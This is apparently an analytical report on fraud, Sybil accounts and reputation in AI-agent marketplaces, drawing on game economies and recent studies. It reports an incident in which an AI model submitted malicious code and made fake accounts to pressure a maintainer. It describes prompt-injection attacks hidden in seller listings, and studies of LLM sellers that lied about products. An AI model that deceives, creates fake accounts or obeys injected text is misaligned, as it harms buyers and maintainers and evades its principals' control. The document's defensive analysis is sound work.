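In *Update on our ongoing battle against bots*, Jagex's chief operating officer called the bots' return an "inevitable" result of restoring free trade and admitted that "the war is not going in our favour". By October, people were creating 100,000 to 200,000 bot accounts a day, according to PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*.

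That event was a mass ban combined with a technical change that disabled an estimated 98 percent of bots. Activity in the game then fell by 60 percent, so bots had apparently accounted for more than half of it. About 150,000 of the banned accounts were paying subscribers, and Engadget puts the lost revenue at $750,000 a month. An agent marketplace that charges a fee on each sale would have the same incentive to leave fake customers alone.

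The technical change probably mattered more than the bans. At the earlier rate of account creation, farmers could have replaced 1.5 million accounts in about one to two weeks, but new accounts were of little use without working software.

The following month Jagex brought back a much narrower trade limit. In *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, chief executive Gerhard announced that new free accounts could give away only 25,000 coins a day until they bought a membership, and expected the limit to make disposable accounts a hundred times less effective. It didn't affect existing players, and newcomers could still receive gifts of any size. Because the limit applied only to the giver, a seller with 400 free accounts could still deliver 10 million coins in a day. Farmers could also buy memberships, and many did. Jagex later reported in *The War against Bots Continues* that it had banned 20,000 paying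 accounts for gold farming in one night.

The rise and fall of botting fits the trade limits well. The break-even rule explains why, since a bot that can't deliver its gold has no income, however long it survives. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from Jagex, which was defending its own decisions, rather than from an independent count, though companies don't usually exaggerate how badly they are losing. Jagex was also changing its detection software during these years, so the trade limits may not explain the whole pattern.

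Reducing demand also lowers gold farmers' income. In one week, Jagex banned 2,300 players for buying gold, including one who had spent 140 days in the game, according to Jagex's *Bots and Real-World Trading Update*. A ban hurts such a buyer far more than a farmer with a disposable account. Jagex's bonds, which gave buyers a legal alternative, cut the wealth from gold farming by more than 80 percent soon after launch, according to MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system*. Gold farming still continued, as the later VAT case showed.

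### Suing the people who sell bots

Operators have also sued the makers of bot software. The leading American case is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in December 2010. MDY had sold about 120,000 licences for Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft while its owner was away, and had altered it to avoid Warden, Blizzard's detection software. In an analysis that became an exhibit in the case, Castronova estimated that bots indirectly cost Blizzard about $18 million a year.

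Blizzard argued that players who used a bot broke their licence and so infringed its copyright, which would have made MDY liable for helping them. The court rejected this argument because it treated the ban on bots as a contractual promise, and breaking such a promise infringes copyright only if it also involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. But the court held that MDY had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by selling a tool to get past Warden, which controlled access to the live game world.

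Jagex won a two-year case under the same law against the makers of iBot, a RuneScape bot. According to Jagex, the makers had to pay damages, hand over the names of people who sold add-ons for the bot, and pay at least $1 million if they ever broke the injunction.

Little of this helps an agent marketplace, which invites automated customers and has no equivalent of Warden for them to evade. Its rules against fake accounts would be contractual promises like Blizzard's. The marketplace could still sue a principal who broke one if it knew who the principal was.

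### Who answers for an agent

Automation is not an offence in an agent marketplace, so the operator needs to know who is responsible for each agent and how many agents each principal controls. A company that openly runs a thousand agents may be an excellent customer, but if it presents them as unrelated, it could collect a thousand sign-up credits and have the agents review one another.

Trading-network analysis is the detection method that carries over best to agent marketplaces. Ling and colleagues have already used a form of it to trace x402 wallets to common sources of money. In a game, many accounts paying into one collector account is a sign of farming. Among agents, the same pattern shows common control but does not prove an offence, since the collector may be an honest company's treasury.

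New wallets are free, so banning them one at a time will deter no one. There are four main alternatives:

| Measure | What it makes harder | Cost to privacy | Cost to open entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifier | Denying what an agent did earlier | Others may be able to follow all its purchases | Very low |
| Verified principal | Posing as many people | High, unless the proof hides the name | Shuts out people without accepted documents |
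| Deposit | Replacing banned agents cheaply | Low | Hard on poor sellers and large fleets |
| Limit per principal | Collecting one benefit many times | The marketplace must link a principal's agents | Low for small users |

Identifiers are the easiest measure to introduce but the least effective on their own. An ERC-8004 identity token refers to an agent but doesn't prove who controls it. A principal can register a thousand tokens and sell one with a good record. On a public ledger, a permanent identifier also lets a company's competitors see what its agents are buying.

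Reliable checks on principals' identities deal directly with the problem of one party posing as many. RuneScape's experience with stolen cards shows that a valid card number proves little about who is using it. Passport checks are stronger, but they would leave every small marketplace holding sensitive documents. A less intrusive method is for one trusted issuer to check the documents and give each person a cryptographic credential. The credential shows each marketplace a different pseudonym, which stays the same on every visit, so the marketplace can count a person's agents without learning their name. People could still rent out their credentials, and one owner can set up several companies.

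A deposit raises the cost of an account but costs honest users little, because they get it back. It works only if the marketplace catches some cheats before returning their money. If it catches one in five, a $10 deposit costs a cheat only $2 on average. But $10 is a lot for small sellers. It is what a seller earns from a thousand x402 sales at the median price, and the providers that Ramji and colleagues counted took in an average of about $121 each over 157 days. The marketplace shouldn't keep the deposits it confiscates, because it would then profit from false accusations.

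Marketplaces should limit what each principal can gain, such as free credit, rather than how many agents it runs. RuneScape's limit on buyers worked because they wanted the gold on an account they had spent months or years building. A fraudster doesn't care which wallet receives the money, so the limit has to apply to a verified principal rather than an account. A marketplace can enforce it only on credits that it holds itself.

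Jagex's rule for new free accounts is probably a better model for a young market. Anyone could join and trade small amounts without giving a name. Principals would need to leave a deposit or verify their identity only to withdraw more than a few dollars or claim a reward. This would let some small frauds through but keep the market open to people who have no passport or have good reasons for privacy.

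These measures target principals who decide to cheat, but an agent may create fake accounts without being told to. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. But a marketplace can't assume that an honest principal's agents will open only the accounts they should.

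CCP holds players responsible for all their accounts, banning every one if any of them breaks the rules. Doing the same to a company with a thousand agents because one misbehaved would be too harsh. It would be fairer to suspend that agent and every account it had created, take any losses from the company's deposit, and ban the company only if the misbehavior continued.

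## Building reputation that cannot be bought cheaply

An agent buying from a seller for the first time needs some sign of whether the work will be good. The usual sign is ratings from earlier customers, which work reasonably well when each rating comes from a different person and sellers expect to keep their names for years. Neither condition holds when a new identity costs a fraction of a cent.

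### How free names break ratings

Suppose a seller of freight price data sends out made-up numbers. Its owner can create ten wallets and have each one give the seller five stars. If the marketplace accepts ratings only from paying customers, each wallet can buy a price table first. The payments come back to the owner, so this wash trading costs only the fees. The same wallets can also give a competitor one star.

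Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and registering a new one. Suppose an unknown seller makes 20 sales a day and a seller with a bad record makes 5. A cheat with a bad record can then go from 5 sales a day to 20 by registering again. The marketplace can remove that gain by sending newcomers as few customers as it sends the worst sellers, but this hurts honest newcomers too. It can also charge for new names. If a seller earns one cent a sale, a new name brings in an extra 15 cents a day, so a $15 registration fee would take 100 days to earn back.

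### What game traders relied on

EverQuest players could not easily escape a bad reputation. Each server had roughly 1,500 people online and most trade took place at one spot, so a player who cheated somebody was likely to meet the victim again, along with the victim's friends. Starting over meant giving up a character that had taken months to build and could sell for hundreds of dollars. That value worked like a deposit, although a cheat could recover much of it by selling the account to someone who didn't know its history.

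Guilds, which are lasting groups of players, let traders judge strangers by the guild they belonged to. A trader who was cheated could complain to the leader of the cheat's guild, who could make the cheat repay the money or expel him. Leaders had a reason to act because one cheat could hurt trade for everyone in the guild. But membership was weak evidence of honesty if the member had fooled the guild. In 2005, members of EVE Online's Guiding Hand Social Club spent about a year working their way up inside another player corporation before stealing what was in its hangars.

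For expensive trades, players used a middleman whom both sides already trusted. EVE Online's largest ships could not dock at stations for many years, so players could not sell them through the ordinary market. Many buyers and sellers went to a player named Chribba, who charged a fee to hold the payment and the ship until both sides had kept their side of the deal. A middleman like this has a good reason to stay honest as long as he expects to earn more from future fees than the largest deal he is holding is worth.

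Forum vouches were easier to get and less reliable. Past customers posted in a trader's thread to confirm that a deal had gone well. Careful readers checked how long those customers had been on the forum and whether anyone respected them, and they gave almost no weight to a vouch from a week-old account.

### The ERC-8004 registries in practice

ERC-8004 lets agents leave vouches but offers no easy way to tell whose vouches matter. Any wallet may rate an agent except those of its registered owner and operators, and the owner can get around this by funding a new wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 to May 13.

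| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing flagged ones | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

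Most of the 173,473 registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a registration file. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC. The 3 to 15 percent in the table are agents whose file listed a service. The study's abstract calls these service endpoints "live", but the study did not check whether the services worked, so the working share may be lower. Registrations have still kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October.

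The ratings in the table add up to 155,300. Ramji and colleagues cite the same study but give a total of fewer than 4,000. They probably misread it, because the only figures that match theirs are Ethereum's 3,058 ratings and the 3,767 reviewers across all three chains. The larger total is correct, but those ratings came from very few wallets.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because the standard sets no common scale. On Base, 732 entries labelled "revenue" average about 1,640, while all 2,946 entries labelled "trade" are zero. Even under the label "review", some people on Ethereum scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of whatever entries the caller selects.

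Because a rating can be almost any number, a single one can ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this but would not help much against inflated scores. To raise an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a threshold *t*, an attacker needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs 4 × 5 / 10, or two, perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent on each chain needed only one, so the last row of the table is the fee for submitting one rating. Among agents on Base that had received any traceable payment, the median had taken in $0.70, about 259 times that fee.

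Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or a trimmed average. An attacker must write more than half of the ratings to control a median. But the average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, so five fake ratings would usually be enough and would cost about 1.4 cents.

They also recommend requiring proof of a real transaction with each rating. On each chain, at most 1.2 percent of the ratings they could check included a payment proof, and 93.8 percent of Base reviewers had never made the type of payment that x402 uses. Some of those reviewers may be honest customers who pay from one wallet and rate from another. The rule would be worth having, but sellers could still get real proofs by paying themselves from other wallets they own.

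### How the study found Sybils

A new wallet usually needs coins for fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues traced the first coins in each reviewer's wallet back to their source, including across chains, and treated reviewers with the same source as one suspected campaign. They did not count smart contracts as a common source because they regarded them as shared infrastructure.

This method can flag honest reviewers. Exchanges often pay many customers from the same few wallets, so two strangers who withdrew their first coins from one exchange could look like part of the same campaign. Xiong and colleagues don't mention removing exchange wallets. The method would also flag a company that openly runs several reviewing agents.

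The rule can also miss cheats. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, which the rule exempts. The researchers found this group by tracing who had used the contract. Each of the 80 wallets gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them had no further activity.

Despite these problems, the largest groups are convincing evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that chain's total. Twenty unrelated customers of one exchange would be very unlikely to do that.

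Shared funding doesn't prove that owners were using the wallets to praise their own agents. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median score by 7 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 10.3 on BSC and 9.0 on Base. Many ratings on Base concern risk, so some of the flagged wallets may belong to automated assessors that score every agent they find. A buyer should still give these ratings less weight, because 20 wallets with the same owner reflect only one opinion.

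### Anduin: counting money that an attacker cannot get back

Ramji and colleagues built Anduin, a system that rates providers using only x402 payments, not reviews. For a given buyer, it finds other buyers who have paid the same providers, then scores the providers they use that are new to the first buyer. This resembles asking guildmates where they shop, except that these buyers are strangers who have a provider in common.

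In this small example, Agent A has paid a map service and is considering a freight seller. The amounts are total payments.

```
                    +--$7-- Buyer B --$6--+
                    |                     |
Agent A --$4-- Map service          Freight seller
                    |                     |
                    +--$2-- Buyer C --$3--+
```

An attacker wants his own shop to rank above the freight seller. Simple ways of scoring sellers make this very cheap, because money that his wallets pay to his shop is still his. At 1.7 cents per payment, the average fee that Ramji and colleagues use, the costs are:

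| Scoring rule | Freight seller's score | How the attacker beats it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count everyone who paid the seller | 2 | Three wallets pay his shop | $0.05 |
| Count only buyers who share a provider with A | 2 | Three wallets each pay the map service a tiny sum, then pay his shop | $0.10 |
| Add up what those buyers spent at the seller | $9 | One wallet pays the map service a tiny sum, then pays his shop $10 | $0.03 |

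Anduin instead treats each payment total as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from A to the freight seller. The route through B can carry $6, the smaller of its two amounts, and the route through C can carry $2. But both routes start with A's pipe to the map service, which can carry only $4, so the score is 4 rather than 8. The attacker can't widen that pipe because only A can make A's payments.

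Under this strict version, no seller reached through the map service can score more than 4, so good sellers often tie. Ramji and colleagues found ties for 78 percent of buyers, so they tried two looser versions. One lets B and C each use A's full $4. B then contributes 4 and C contributes 2, for a score of 6. The other, which they prefer, multiplies A's $4 by the number of connecting buyers and lets them share the result. B and C then share $8, of which B can use $6 and C $2, for a score of 8.

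To beat a score of 8, the attacker must pay the map service more than $8 in total from his wallets. He can create as many wallets as he likes, but the money goes to somebody else's business and he doesn't get it back. Ramji and colleagues proved that in all three versions an attacker's score cannot exceed what he has paid to outside providers.

They tested the system on payments from the 90 days before June 21, 2026, and on 813 buyers who, in the following month, paid an established provider for the first time. Each buyer had an average of about 381 candidates, so a random guess would be right about 0.3 percent of the time.

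| Scoring rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost as a share of their spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count everyone who paid the seller | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Count only buyers who share a provider | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Anduin, preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

With a different weighting of payments, Anduin's accuracy rises to 23.6 percent. The paper's headline claims compare this accuracy with one rival's 3.7 percent, and Anduin's attack cost of 20 percent of spending with a different rival's 0.9 percent. The only rival with an attack cost of 0.9 percent is almost exactly as accurate as Anduin. Anduin's actual achievement is therefore similar accuracy at 23 times the attack cost, which is still a good result.

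Counting everyone looks even safer in the table only because a few popular providers have so many recorded payments. The $217,539 is entirely fees for about 12.8 million fake payments. At Coinbase's charge of a tenth of a cent per payment, the same attack would cost about $12,800. Getting into the top ten would cost only $848, even at the higher fee.

Anduin is also cheaper to attack selectively than the 20 percent figure suggests. The biggest buyer in the test had spent $12,612, but an attacker could reach first place on that buyer's list for $291. For $554, the attacker could reach the top 25 on all 813 buyers' lists, and agents that compare several sellers before choosing would be exposed to this.

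A larger weakness is that payments don't record whether the customer was happy. Anduin predicts where a buyer will spend money next, so a seller who took money for useless data keeps the credit for those sales. The predictions may also look better than they are. Ling and colleagues concluded that a "manufactured economy" dominates the count of x402 payments, and if one owner's wallets all visit the same services, the next service is easy to predict.

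The security proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. If he owned the map service in the example, his wallets' payments to it would come back to him. In both looser versions, each extra wallet could then add up to $4 to his freight shop's score for the price of two fees. The strict version would still limit him to $4. A patient attacker could get into this position by running a good one-cent service for a while, much as the Guiding Hand's members did honest work for their victims.

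Buyers with no history get no scores, and a new seller gets none until a buyer with a shared provider tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which someone has to choose. One payment is enough to produce some scores, but few buyers in their data stayed long enough to build much history.

All four researchers did this work at Circle, which would benefit if sellers needed a history of stablecoin payments to attract customers. That doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, but an independent test of the system on other payment data would be useful.

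Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider, instead of the dollars, raised accuracy to 25.5 percent, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gave it. The main attack tests left this version out because the paper had no way to put a dollar value on waiting. But waiting still hinders a cheat, as it did in EverQuest, because an attacker who can create a thousand wallets in a minute still needs a month to give them a month of history.

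### Vouches with a spending limit

AgentValve adds a monetary limit to forum-style vouching, so each agent trusts certain others only up to a set amount. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity. Good feedback releases it for reuse, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to members of a fraud ring. Honest buyers can then have at most $20 at risk with the ring, even if the ring creates thousands of fake members who trust each other without limit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limit. The system caps the loss but doesn't refund it, since the seller receives the money immediately.

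A malicious buyer could instead leave bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents, but he would first have to buy from honest sellers and approve their work. If chains can have at most four links, every $10 he spends lets him destroy at most $30 of that trust.

AgentValve needs a group of honest agents to provide the first trust, so somebody has to choose them. Approving a common payment with it also costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 report but not for a one-cent lookup. Paid middlemen are also impractical for small payments. Ramji and colleagues note that services that hold a payment while an evaluator checks the work can have a $1 minimum.

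### Penalising sellers when nobody can check the product

Even in a marketplace that keeps out fake customers, a popular seller can still be dishonest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers run by language models in a simulated market built from real product catalogues. Each seller knew some of a product's true features, saw its rivals' listings and wrote its own. The sellers were instructed to be honest, but under competitive pressure 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the type of pressure.

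The marketplace in the simulation can't check the features. It sees only complaints, and some satisfied customers complain by mistake. A penalty for every complaint therefore hurts honest sellers. Yang and colleagues designed a rule called CARP, which reduces a seller's reputation, measured from 0 to 1, by

*c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

whenever the complaint rate is above 7.5 percent, and by nothing otherwise. The marketplace chooses *c*, the overall strength.

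With *c* = 1, an honest seller with a 5 percent complaint rate loses nothing. A liar with a perfect reputation and a 17.5 percent complaint rate loses 1 × (1 + 3.6) × 0.1 = 0.46, or 2.3 stars out of five. A liar with the same complaint rate and a reputation of 0.25 loses 0.19, or about one star. The rule penalizes trusted sellers more on the assumption that their customers check claims less carefully, so each lie causes fewer complaints. The 3.6 depends on that assumption, not on measurements of real buyers.

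In the simulation, honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 96 percent under each of three established methods, 91 percent under a strong flat penalty, and 89 percent under CARP without the 7.5 percent allowance. CARP also had the best combined result for consumers and honest sellers with all four language models the researchers tried.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by taking sales away from sellers that lied. By itself, it barely changed how much the models lied. Their behaviour changed when the researchers' software sent a seller a short note after its reputation fell. The note said that a change to the seller's listing had reduced its sales and that it should reverse the change, but didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most,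 Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note sent at the same moments had almost no effect. Explaining the penalty in advance didn't work well either, and about half of the added claims were still false.

A marketplace could send such a note with each drop in rating, but it couldn't make somebody else's agent read it. All four models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models may work out why their sales fell, or be better at staying just under 7.5 percent. When the researchers told their models to try that, the models lied too much and lost their reputations.

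The simulation also did not account for identities that are cheap to create. A rival with a few hundred wallets could buy from an honest seller, file false complaints and push the rate past 7.5 percent, and CARP would punish the most trusted seller hardest. The marketplace would need to give little weight to complaints from wallets with no other history, much as forum readers ignored vouches from new accounts.

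A seller that CARP has reduced to one star can register again under a new name. The marketplace could limit this by capping a new name's earnings at, say, $1 until buyers have had time to complain. A cheat could then earn at most $1 from each discarded name, and a $1 registration fee would remove the profit. An honest newcomer selling one-cent lookups would have to make 100 sales to earn the fee back.

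## Protecting agents from scams and manipulation

Ratings show how a seller has behaved so far, but a seller with a good record can still cheat the next buyer. EVE Online has an unusually long record of scams because its developer, CCP, treats most fraud between players as part of the game. Jagex, Valve and Linden Lab tried harder to stop fraud, so their worlds are more useful for judging remedies.

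### Five weaknesses that scammers used

Some scams relied on changing a trade after the other player had checked it but before they accepted. RuneScape scammers would put a valuable item in the trade window, wait until the other player was about to accept, and swap it for a cheap one that looked similar.

Other scammers asked for payment first. In Jita, EVE's main trading hub, characters offer to double any money people send them. Some return double on small sums, then keep the first large one. A player called Erotica 1 told victims they had qualified for a "bonus round" and persuaded them to hand over everything they owned in the game. CCP banned Erotica 1 in 2014, after another player publicised a recording of a victim's long and humiliating voice call, but it continued to allow offers to double money.

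EVE's best-known contract scam was cleverer because it used only real offers in the game's own market. Suppose a module is worth 5 million ISK. The scammer posts an order to buy one for 100 million and separately offers one for sale at 60 million. A victim buys the module, expecting to make 40 million by reselling it to the first order, but the resale fails because the scammer's account is empty. The scam worked because a fully trained character had to set aside only about 24 percent of a buy order's value. CCP ended it in 2020 by requiring the full amount.

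On Steam, Valve's game store, thieves impersonated the victim's trading partner. They used fake login pages to get into the victim's account and create an API key, a code that lets software read and cancel the account's trade offers. When the victim arranged a trade, the thief's program cancelled it and replaced it with an identical one involving an account that had copied the partner's name and picture. The victim then confirmed the trade on a phone, believing it was the original.

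Players lost the most money to investment fraud. Phaser Inc., an investment scheme in EVE Online, promised returns of about 5 percent a week, which would compound to more than twelve times the deposit in a year. It paid early investors with later investors' money, and in 2011 its managers left with more than a trillion ISK.

### EVE Online's player-run banks

Banks were harder to judge than Phaser because some did make loans. EVE's software had no banks, so players took deposits into ordinary characters' accounts, paid interest and lent the money to other players. Whoever controlled those accounts could take everything in them.

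In August 2006, the manager of the EVE Intergalactic Bank, a player called Cally, took the bank's money. He claimed to have taken 790 billion ISK and published a long video explaining how. CCP let him keep the money because he had broken a promise but had not broken the game's rules.

EBANK, which opened later, was larger and had several people in charge. In 2009 one of its leaders, who played as Ricdic, took about 200 billion ISK and sold it for roughly $5,100. He said he needed the money for a house deposit and medical bills. CCP banned him for selling ISK for real money, not for stealing it. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings.

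The remaining managers later froze all accounts and disclosed that the bank was about 1.2 trillion ISK short. Ricdic's theft explains at most a sixth of that. Unpaid loans were a large part of the problem, and depositors could not have predicted them from the bank's record of paying interest on time. Having several managers didn't protect depositors either, because one manager could still move the money alone.

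### Ginko Financial and the ban on unlicensed banks

An avatar called Nicholas Portocarrero ran Ginko Financial, a bank in Second Life, and promised depositors returns of more than 40 percent a year. Residents deposited and withdrew money through virtual cash machines across Second Life.

In late July 2007, Linden Lab banned gambling in Second Life. Casinos closed, and worried residents began withdrawing their money from Ginko. The bank limited withdrawals and soon couldn't pay at all. In August it converted deposits into bonds, which traded at a small fraction of their face value. Ginko owed about 200 million Linden dollars, or $750,000. To pay 40 percent on that, it needed about $300,000 in profit a year, and Portocarrero never showed convincingly where that profit could come from.

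Linden Lab did not compensate the depositors. On January 8, 2008, after complaints about other banks, it announced that from January 22 nobody could use an object in Second Life to offer interest or any other direct return on an investment without proof of a government registration or a bank charter. Residents withdrew what they could before the deadline, causing runs on the remaining banks. Even an honest bank would have had trouble, because it had lent out its deposits and couldn't call in the loans in time.

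The ban was still a good rule, though it would have helped far more before Ginko grew. Linden Lab could enforce the ban because it controlled every cash machine. An agent marketplace can refuse to list any unlicensed service that takes deposits and promises a return, but it can't stop agents from paying such a service directly. The marketplace should probably adopt the rule before anyone has deposits to lose. An agent with idle stablecoins is a likely customer for a scheme like Ginko, because it would treat a week of on-time interest payments as good evidence that the scheme is sound.

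### What each remedy stopped

The two-step trade window was introduced to counter scams in which a player switches the goods during a trade. Both players place their items on a first screen and accept, and any change cancels both acceptances. A second screen then lists the final exchange, which neither player can alter, and both must accept again. RuneScape also flashes a warning where a player has removed an item.

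Chribba provided escrow for buyers of EVE's largest ships, and EVE's item contracts provide it automatically. The game holds the seller's goods and releases them only when the buyer pays. For deliveries, EVE also makes the haulier leave collateral, which goes to the customer if the cargo doesn't arrive. Scammers abused this by setting the collateral far above the cargo's value, then destroying the haulier's ship on the way. Designers of any system that pays customers when a job fails have to consider whether a customer could profit by causing the failure.

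| Remedy | What it stopped | What still worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step trade window | Last-second switches | Deals that the victim misunderstood |
| Escrow | Taking the payment and leaving | Bad goods that matched their description |
| Item inspection | Lookalikes and false claims about an item's recorded properties | False claims about what it would sell for |
| Delayed trades | Emptying a stolen account before its owner noticed | Frauds that the victim discovered after the delay |

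Inspection was reliable in games because the operator's database recorded what every item was. When a player hovered over a sword, the description came from the server and the seller couldn't edit it. A marketplace has no such database for a freight price table, so the buyer's agent reads a description that the seller wrote.

### Steam's trade holds

Valve began delaying trades in response to account theft. In its December 2015 notice *Security and Trading*, it wrote that thieves were taking over and emptying around 77,000 accounts every month. Theft complaints had increased twentyfold since it introduced trading. The victims included professional players and experienced traders, so Valve couldn't just blame careless beginners. It had been replacing stolen items with copies, but the thieves kept or sold the originals, so each replacement made the item less scarce.

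Valve asked traders to confirm each trade on a separate device. If they hadn't been using its phone app for at least a week, it held their outgoing trades for up to three days, and it later raised that limit to 15 days. At first, the hold was only one day for trades between people who had been friends for more than a year.

Players complained that they now needed a smartphone to trade normally and that prices could move during a hold. Valve accepted that the extra steps made Steam harder to use, but said the alternative was to shut trading down. Players complained again in 2018, when Valve barred them from trading a Counter-Strike item for seven days after receiving it. Valve argued that few items were traded more than once a week, and that many of the exceptions moved through automated accounts used in scams.

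The 77,000 figure dates from before the holds, so it shows the scale of the problem but not whether the holds reduced it. The holds also didn't protect phone app users from the fake-partner scam, because their trades weren't held and they confirmed the wrong trade themselves. In July 2025 Valve began letting Counter-Strike players reverse all their trades from the previous seven days, which helps victims of this scam.

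An agent that needs a freight price now can't wait three days for it. A hold makes more sense when something unusual happens, such as a seller changing the address where it receives payment or an agent making its first large payment to a stranger. Those events are rare for honest traders, so holds would seldom delay them.

### Manipulating an agent that buys

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents fall for the same kinds of claims as people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The team, mostly at Microsoft, invented the customers and their orders. Each customer wanted one to three items from a Mexican restaurant, or services from a contractor, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

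A buying agent had to search, ask businesses about prices and extras, and pay for one offer. If the purchase met every requirement, the customer gained twice the average price of the items minus the price paid. Otherwise, the customer got no value and lost the payment.

The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One falsely claimed a mention in the Michelin Guide, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and another warned of food poisoning at competitors. Two more used prompt injection, which means hiding commands to an AI model in text it reads as data. The milder version told agents to always choose that restaurant. The stronger one described a made-up emergency involving an E. coli outbreak at one rival and an FBI investigation of others.

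Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when exposed to the injections, and ordinary false advertising also drew some of their purchases.

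Another weakness all the models shared was favoring the first offer they received, which they took between 60 and 100 percent of the time. They rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but it was sometimes smaller. When GPT-4.1 bought from contractors, it chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold advantage. These figures don't measure how much money the agents lost by choosing this way.

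In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but still didn't do better.

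All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But the marketplace can address the problem now by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them to the buyer together, in random order, so that sellers gain nothing by responding first. This works as a trade window for agents and, unlike Valve's holds, adds almost no delay.

### Sellers with money at stake

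Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied the seller's side of the sale. Sellers privately chose whether to supply high or low quality, and chose what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. GPT-4o played every buyer and seller, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

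In the second version of the market, a seller could attach a warrant to a product, which meant putting money in escrow as a guarantee. For a product advertised as high quality, the stake was $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and if it was false, the buyer received the $8. The platform fixed all prices, which gave sellers these profits:

| What the seller does | Profit per sale |
| --- | --- |
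| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 |
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 |
| Sells low quality as high quality and gets away with it | $6 |
| Does the same under a warrant and loses a challenge | −$2 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller who lies under warranty earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. That is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once *p* exceeds one quarter, so buyers don't need to check every claim. They also have a reason to check, because a cheated buyer who challenges gains $3 instead of losing $4.

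| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13 percent of sales to 3 percent, and both sides earned more. When questioned before they acted, all sellers in the ratings-only market showed an intention to cheat as the market neared its end. This finding is less reliable because it is based on the models' answers rather than their actions, and about seven in eight sales were honest.

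The researchers also put sellers under financial pressure by sending them messages about higher platform fees, a price war or heavy debts. With warrants, counterfeit sales averaged 0 under the higher fees, 1 under the debts and 8 in the price war. The price war average was hardly better than the 9.8 without warrants, and both varied a lot between runs. Oddly, sellers without warrants cheated far less under any of these pressures than in the calm market (45.8 counterfeit sales on average). This may be because sellers could message one another only in the pressure tests. The study used one old model and five runs, and a change in setup like this can affect the results as much as the warrants do.

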